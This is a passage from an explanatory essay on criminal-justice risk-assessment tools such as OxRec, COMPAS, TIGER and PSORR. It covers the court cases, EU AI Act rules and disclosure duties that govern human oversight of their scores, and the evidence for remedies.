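The inspectors warned the probation organisations in July 2025, and the service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn. It paused its use of OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. The new state secretary explained in answers to parliamentary questions that the service could not have paused it earlier, because so many officers first needed new working arrangements (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*). At the usual rate, officers would have completed about 25,000 more assessments between the warning and the pause. The delay is perhaps the best evidence of how much the service depended on the tool. If officers had used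 OxRec only as a final check on judgements they had already reached, they could have gone without it at much shorter notice.

While OxRec is paused, officers assess risk using structured professional judgement, and a colleague reviews the result. The service still uses three other tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. It intends to resume using OxRec once it has checked the software and examined whether the items on income and neighbourhood discriminate. The government has promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026.

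### When only disagreement needs a reason

Dutch officers had to justify rejecting a score but not accepting one. Such a rule makes it easier to agree with the score, especially for someone with several reports to finish. It can still be a good rule if it protects the person with the most to lose.

Since 2017, when New York's parole board refuses release despite favourable COMPAS results, its regulations have required it to identify the scale it is departing from and tell the prisoner why, with a reason specific to him. The board may still refuse, and the regulations impose no matching duty when it grants release despite unfavourable results. Michigan's rule is stricter for prisoners with a high probability of parole, because the board may refuse them only for reasons on a statutory list.

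Neither rule helps a prisoner whose score is wrongly unfavourable. When New York's board refused Glenn Rodríguez parole in 2016, he had a high score for prison misconduct, apparently because of one mistaken answer. The later regulation would not have required the board to explain its reliance on that score, because the refusal was consistent with the score. A board could close this gap by also giving reasons when it relies on a high score that the prisoner disputes. This would take more time, but only in cases where someone has pointed to a possible mistake.

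Reasons are also easy to standardise. A board that refuses many low-risk prisoners may use the same sentence about the seriousness of the crime each time. The duty to give reasons then protects prisoners only if a court or another body reads the reasons and rejects those that could apply to anyone.

### Scores that outlive an override

A score can remain part of a case even when an official departs from it. In the Netherlands, OxRec's percentage appeared in the report even when the officer disagreed with it. Suppose the tool put a man's risk at 55 per cent, but the officer knew he had stopped drinking and found work, and judged it medium. The prosecutor would receive both assessments and could quote the higher one. A precise figure may also seem more objective than an officer's explanation, although OxRec's percentages came from the wrong formula.

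In Catalonia, prison staff can change the risk level that RisCanvi produces, and prosecutors have cited its scores in parole proceedings. If staff have lowered a prisoner's level, a prosecutor who can still see the original score could use it to oppose his release. The score could then still influence the decision, even though the override had changed the staff's advice. The case would still be counted as an override, which would make it look as if human judgement had prevailed.

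It would be better to keep the original score than to delete it, because a judge may need it to see that staff have been too generous, and researchers need it to find out whether overrides improve predictions. The reason for the change should appear next to the score wherever the score is shown, so that people don't quote one without the other.

### Who holds the discretion now?

When a score settles the outcome, the decision passes to the people who designed the rule and the instrument. In Louisiana, legislators decided that a moderate rating should end a prisoner's chance of a hearing, but who gets that rating depends on items, weights and thresholds that the corrections department and university researchers developed for another purpose. Similarly, Congress named the risk bands that can lead to earlier release from federal prison and left the Justice Department to develop the instrument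 that assigns people to them.

It is hard to tell from a band's name where its cut-offs were set. In the Netherlands, a man was rated high risk on OxRec if his chance of any new offence was above 50 per cent, or his chance of a violent one was above 30 per cent. On the STATIC-99R, which the same officers use for sexual offences, "high" starts at 19.6 per cent. The officers see only points and a band on the STATIC-99R, not a percentage, so they could easily assume that "high" means the same on both tools.

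A parole board member who refuses a prisoner does so under her own name, at a hearing where the prisoner can try to persuade her, whereas the people who set a threshold decide thousands of cases at once and meet none of the people affected. A threshold does have the advantage of treating people with the same record alike, and a legislature can debate it in public, which is hard to do with the habits of individual board members. But if the law requires only "low risk", someone else chooses the threshold. For that debate to happen, legislators would have to vote on the number itself, knowing how many people fall on each side and how many of them reoffend.

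Making the right to a hearing depend on a risk score also allows the rule to change without a vote. If Louisiana adopts the separate versions of TIGER now in development for men and women, some prisoners will probably move from moderate to low risk and gain the right to a hearing, while others move from low to moderate and lose it, although their records, their conduct and the law have not changed.

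## What does the law require of the human decision-maker?

In most places officials may use a risk score as long as a person makes the final decision. Courts and legislatures have been much less clear about what that person must do with the score, or how to check that they did it. In the leading American case, a Wisconsin judge cited COMPAS scores from a report that warned against using them to decide whether to imprison someone.

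### Loomis and the five warnings

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three on terms that let the judge consider them. COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales: misconduct before trial, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The judge mentioned the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

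Wisconsin's highest court considered three grounds of appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis argued first that he could not check the accuracy of his scores, because the company that sold COMPAS kept the tool's weights secret. The court replied that he could check the answers used to calculate them. His report listed 21 questions and answers, including 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody from parole, and he had the same copy as the judge. That would have let him correct a wrong answer, but not find out how much it had affected his scores. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, could work that out only by comparing his results with other prisoners'.

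Loomis's second argument was that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence. The court agreed that it would be a problem if the score determined the sentence, but thought a score considered alongside other facts gave the judge more information about the defendant. It expected judges to disregard scores that did not fit the rest of the evidence. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases. The department also acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures on supervision would get a medium or high score for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence.

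Finally, Loomis objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The two sides disagreed about how it did so, which was hard to settle because the formula was secret. The court held that including sex made the predictions more accurate, which is consistent with the overestimates for women in Broward County. In 1976 the US Supreme Court had rejected statistics about young people's drinking as a reason to sell beer to women at 18 but to men only at 21. That ruling relied on the right to equal protection, which Loomis had not invoked.

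The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use a risk score. They may use it to help decide whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and what conditions to set. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it cannot be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

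These rules are hard to apply together. A judge who gives probation to a man with a low score and prison to an otherwise similar man with a high score has used the score to decide who goes to prison. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, predicted that a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely.

The court accepted that COMPAS had not determined Loomis's sentence, partly because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without it. The judge said this at a later hearing about whether his own sentence should stand, and although it may be true, it can't be verified. Under the court's test, a judge who relied heavily on a score can usually defend the sentence by listing other reasons. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

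The Supreme Court of Wisconsin also required any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment to include the limits on its use and five warnings:

- The company has kept the weights and the calculation secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS rates minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often.
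- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study in Wisconsin.
- Its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argued that these warnings would not work because they encourage judges to be sceptical without telling them how sceptical to be. A judge who reads that COMPAS is untested in Wisconsin still does not know whether a high score there means a 60 per cent risk or a 30 per cent one. The warnings also omit the findings of two studies that the court discussed. A 2007 report found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted recidivism among California's prisoners, and a 2010 study found it acceptable for general recidivism but not for violence.

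The comment also predicted that judges would defer to a risk score because it looked expert and official bodies had endorsed such tools. That prediction has held up less well, since judges in Virginia often ignored their tool even though they received no such warnings. The objection about missing information is stronger. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had struggled to understand COMPAS even after written and oral argument. She would have required sentencing judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant. That would be more demanding than a printed warning, but a judge could do it properly only with evidence that Wisconsin did not have.

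### Ewert and the duty to check

Canada's highest court instead required the prison service to obtain the evidence. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The Correctional Service of Canada assessed psychopathy and the risk of reoffending with five tools that had been developed and tested mostly on non-Indigenous people. Matychuk writes in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* that the results can affect security classification, parole hearings and escorted absences.

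A Canadian statute requires the Correctional Service of Canada to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine judges held that test results count as information and that the service had broken the law. It had long known of concerns that its tools might be less accurate for Indigenous offenders, but it kept using them without doing the research it could have done to check. The other two judges thought "information" meant facts such as a prisoner's age and criminal record, and that the service only had to record the scores correctly.

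The majority's reading made the case much easier for Ewert to prove. He only had to show that the service had failed to find out whether the tools were wrong about Indigenous prisoners. Showing that they were wrong would have been very difficult without the service's data. His constitutional claims did require such evidence, and they failed because he could not show that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. If Wisconsin had a similar statute, Loomis could have argued that the state had to validate COMPAS locally before using it.

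The remedy was limited to a declaration that the service had broken the law. The court's plain-language summary, *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), explains that Ewert would still have to apply for judicial review to challenge any decision about him. The litigation had lasted eighteen years by Matychuk's count. Hill and Wolfe write in *Ewert v. Canada* that outsiders glimpse this kind of prison decision-making only through such cases. Both were lawyers for Aboriginal Legal Services, which intervened in the case, but the length of the litigation supports their point.

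### Can Louisiana apply its rule to past crimes?

The US Constitution forbids *ex post facto* laws, including laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Louisiana's TIGER rule may do this, because it took parole hearings away from people already in prison, such as Calvin Alexander. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence. Removing that chance because of a score that good behaviour cannot lower appears to make the sentence harsher.

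The US Supreme Court's test, from *Garner v. Jones* (2000), is whether a change in parole rules creates a significant risk of longer punishment. The TIGER rule appears to meet it, because prisoners with a moderate rating used to have some chance at a hearing and now have none. In *Garner*, the board could still bring a hearing forward if a prisoner's circumstances changed, but Louisiana's board cannot waive the score. Starr's point about good behaviour also matters, because if a prisoner could lower his score by completing a course, the state could argue that he still had a way to get a hearing.

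The state could reply that parole was never guaranteed and that nobody knows what the board would have decided. Similar arguments have had mixed success in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana. Clarke's *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation* describes a man who needed a simple majority of a parole panel when he committed his crime, but later needed two-thirds of the whole board. The court held that the change might be unconstitutional. But in *Wallace v. Quarterman* (2008), it rejected a challenge to the same voting rule because the effect on the prisoner's time in prison was too speculative. A ban on hearings has a less speculative effect than a stricter vote.

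Kentucky is defending a stricter release law against a similar claim, though that case does not involve risk scores. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) asked for a stay of a ruling against the state, arguing that violent offenders might otherwise go free during the appeal.

A successful challenge in Louisiana could leave the TIGER rule applying to almost no one. The state has abolished parole for nearly all crimes committed after 1 August 2024, so almost everyone the rule affects committed their crime before the rule took effect.

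### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates only AI systems, so an agency must first establish whether its tool is one, and if so, whether the Act bans the use. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits predicting whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling (automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone) or an assessment of personality traits. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026), a Dutch law journal article, concludes that using OxRec without any human involvement would be a prohibited practice. An EU country that copied Louisiana's rule would risk breaking the ban if its tool counted as AI.

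The Act classes systems that help authorities assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk, unless they fall under the ban. Developers and agencies have duties covering data quality, accuracy, transparency and human oversight. Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or reverse the result. Article 26 requires agencies to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The ban has applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

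Article 14 goes further than *Loomis* because it covers the design of the tool as well as the official's behaviour. But an agency might appear to comply by providing an override and a training course. The Dutch probation service already had both, although its training encouraged officers to distrust their own judgement. Article 14 does not require anyone to test officers by planting wrong scores and counting how many officers notice them.

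Data protection law applies whether or not a tool is AI. Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. National law can authorise exceptions but must provide safeguards, including at least the right to have a person intervene. Under this directive, a legislature could therefore let a score alone determine who gets a parole hearing, provided that prisoners could ask for a human review.

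If an officer signs whatever the computer recommends, the decision is arguably still based "solely" on automated processing, even though her name is on the form. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice moved towards this view in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The ruling concerned the General Data Protection Regulation, and courts may not read the criminal justice directive in the same way. If they did, an agency would need to know how strongly its officers rely on a score, and how often they agree with it does not measure this.

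The Dutch government regards OxRec as only an aid. In March 2026 the state secretary told parliament that, according to the probation service, the tool acts as a "mirror" for officers and is not decisive. The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), which contains those answers, also reports no known cases of people demonstrably receiving harsher punishment because of an algorithm. This is weak reassurance, because the government had already said that nobody could reconstruct how the errors affected officers' advice.

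### Is OxRec artificial intelligence?

The Dutch justice inspectorate concluded in February 2026 that OxRec is an AI system, but the probation service disputed this. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions. It may keep learning after it comes into use, but it does not have to. Both sides agree that OxRec does not keep learning, so the dispute is mainly about what "infers" means.

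OxRec's developers used Cox regression, a method from the 1970s for estimating how long patients survive. People choose the factors and the form of the calculation, and a computer finds the weights that best fit past outcomes. The inspectorate calls this machine learning because the computer learned the weights from records of whether and when Swedish prisoners reoffended.

A more complex program, such as a neural network, also detects which combinations of facts matter. It might identify young people with many convictions as a separate risk group, for instance. But Bijlsma and colleagues point out that computer scientists also use the term machine learning for naive Bayes, a method often used in spam filters, even though it too only estimates weights within a fixed structure. The name seems to depend partly on who is using the method and whether they want to explain or predict. OxRec's purpose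 is prediction, which favours the inspectorate's view.

The European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, also support a broad reading. They exclude very simple predictions, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, but OxRec does more than that.

The inspectorate decided that the STATIC-99R and two other tools for sexual offences were not AI because people had devised the scoring rules. This view is harder to defend. Bijlsma and colleagues think the exception for rules devised by people is meant for simpler software, such as a program that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month. The rules in these three tools also came from statistical research. However, a tool that staff complete on paper is not machine-based and so falls outside the Act. Burgess's 1928 points table would therefore be exempt on paper but might not be in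 a spreadsheet, even though it would make the same errors in both.

The article does not choose between a broad and a narrow definition. A broad one could bring much of the ordinary statistics used in education, lending and medicine under the Act, while a narrow one could leave out scores that affect people's liberty. The Court of Justice will have to decide. Legislators could avoid the question by applying the same duties to any score that officials use in decisions about someone's liberty, whatever method produced it.

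### What disclosure reveals

A duty to disclose is of little use if agencies can decide that it does not cover their own tools. California reported in 2025 that its state agencies used no high-risk automated decision systems. In 2026 it acknowledged six, including the score its prison system uses to predict reoffending. That score was already in use at the time of the first report, which would have misled anyone who relied on it.

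Polish authorities acknowledge using a risk assessment tool, PSORR, but have not released the details needed to assess it. The prison service has been introducing PSORR (roughly, "in-depth recidivism risk assessment system") for more than a year, and staff use it for everyone serving at least three months. A prison caseworker, a psychologist and a security officer each answer its questions independently, and courts can consider the result when deciding on early release.

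In December 2025 the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights asked the justice minister for PSORR's source code, its factors and weights, and its false positive and false negative rates. According to the newspaper Rzeczpospolita, the ministry did not provide them. The foundation filed a complaint at the end of July 2026, and the administrative court had not set a hearing date when the newspaper published its report.

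PSORR scores run from 20 to 100 per cent. Monika Gorząch, a defence lawyer, objects that even a prisoner who does everything right cannot get below 20. Paweł Kobes, who studies prison policy at the University of Warsaw, replies that nobody's risk is ever zero. That is true, but it does not justify a minimum of 20 per cent. If the score is a probability, about 20 in every 100 people with the lowest score should reoffend, and the ministry could publish how many do. If 20 is only the bottom of a scale, presenting it as a percentage will mislead judges.

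Tomasz Huminiak, a judge who handles prison cases in Opole, told the newspaper that the written part of the report is often more useful than the percentage, because it shows what staff entered. He weighs the facts differently depending on the crime. Job prospects matter most to him when a man is in prison for failing to pay maintenance, but much less when the man has insulted an officer and needs to control his temper. When PSORR's forecast is negative but the prison governor supports release, the judge has to check the data behind the score. Oversight rules assume this kind of scrutiny, but it depends on the judge being willing to do it. Without PSORR's weights, even Huminiak cannot tell how much a wrong entry has changed the result.

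### Do oversight rules make bad tools acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people are generally unable to oversee algorithms in the way these policies expect. He thinks the policies can make matters worse by legitimising faulty tools without correcting them, because an agency can point to the human in charge as a safeguard and blame that person when something goes wrong. He would require agencies to justify a tool, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence.

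In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a secret tool that nobody had validated in the state, largely because the judge would make the final decision.

American judges have often overridden their tools, some of them with good results, which is some evidence against Green's first argument. But frequent overrides do not show that officials notice wrong scores, which is the purpose of oversight. Dutch officers could override OxRec for years, yet it was an inspection that revealed its faults.

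Another reply is that removing the official can be worse, as it was for Alexander. This does not answer Green, who wants agencies to justify the tool first, not to remove the official. A better reply is that a parole board without a tool is also using an untested method. Blocking a mediocre tool until it meets a high standard could leave prisoners with commissioners who predict less well and whom nobody would ask for their error rates. A fair version of Green's rule would have agencies compare the tool and its oversight with the decisions officials already make.

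### Five remedies and their evidence

The evidence is strongest for testing a tool on local data and refitting it. Local testing revealed overprediction in Minnesota, and in the Netherlands it led OxRec's developers to lower the tool's estimates before the service began using it. But even after local testing, the software may not apply the tested formula, and staff may complete the form incorrectly.

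*Loomis* depends heavily on a right to correct the inputs, which deals with mistakes on the form. A right to complain is not enough. In Rodríguez's case, a coordinator accepted his complaint, but nobody corrected his form before the next hearing. A board could prevent this by not relying on a disputed score until staff have corrected it or explained why they will not.

Officials could also record their own estimate before they see the score. Laboratory studies already do this, so it is practical, and an agency could later compare both estimates with what happened. The practice is less certain to improve final decisions, because an official who has already committed to a hunch might wrongly dismiss an accurate score.

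The evidence that written reasons affect decisions is inconclusive. Virginia's judges gave longer sentences where use of the sex offender tool meant they didn't have to explain them, but anchoring could also account for that. Requiring reasons both for following a score and for departing from it would at least mean that following it was no longer easier. *Loomis* comes close to this by requiring judges to name other factors that support the sentence, but a judge can do that without saying how much the score affected it.

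Publishing error rates would probably help outside reviewers more than judges, since people in Lin and colleagues' experiment overestimated violent reoffending even when they knew the base rate. It would be more useful for a judge to know what share of people with the defendant's score went on to reoffend.

### What former prisoners want

People who have been through parole hearings want help making their own case. In *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole*, Savage, Nava and colleagues (2026) surveyed 31 men who had served a median of 17 years in California. The survey, conducted by post, asked ten open questions about their hearings and the technology they would have liked. One of the researchers had spent more than 25 years in the state's prisons.

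Many of the men said they had learned how the parole board worked mainly from other prisoners, who read hearing transcripts and compiled profiles of the commissioners. Several said commissioners might see Hispanic prisoners in particular as manipulative if they spoke well and showed what they had learned, or as unchanged if they did not. The men wanted tools that would explain terms such as "insight" into a crime, let them practise for hearings and help Spanish-speaking relatives prepare documents.

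They also wanted an app to collect their certificates and match them to the board's criteria. This record would contain evidence of rehabilitation that tools like TIGER leave out. One man thought that a commissioner who went against an AI's favourable assessment would have to "clearly articulate why". Michigan gives much the same protection to prisoners with a high probability of parole.

The survey was small, and all the men had been released, so people still in prison might want something different. The questions mentioned ChatGPT and Gemini as examples but asked about imagined tools, so the answers do not show that any such tool would work. Savage and colleagues recommend designing tools for families, partly because prisons might reject tools made for prisoners or use those tools against them. An app that judged whether a man was suitable for release would need the same checks as any other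 instrument. Commissioners might defer to it too, and a prisoner whose prison offered few courses would have less to enter into it.
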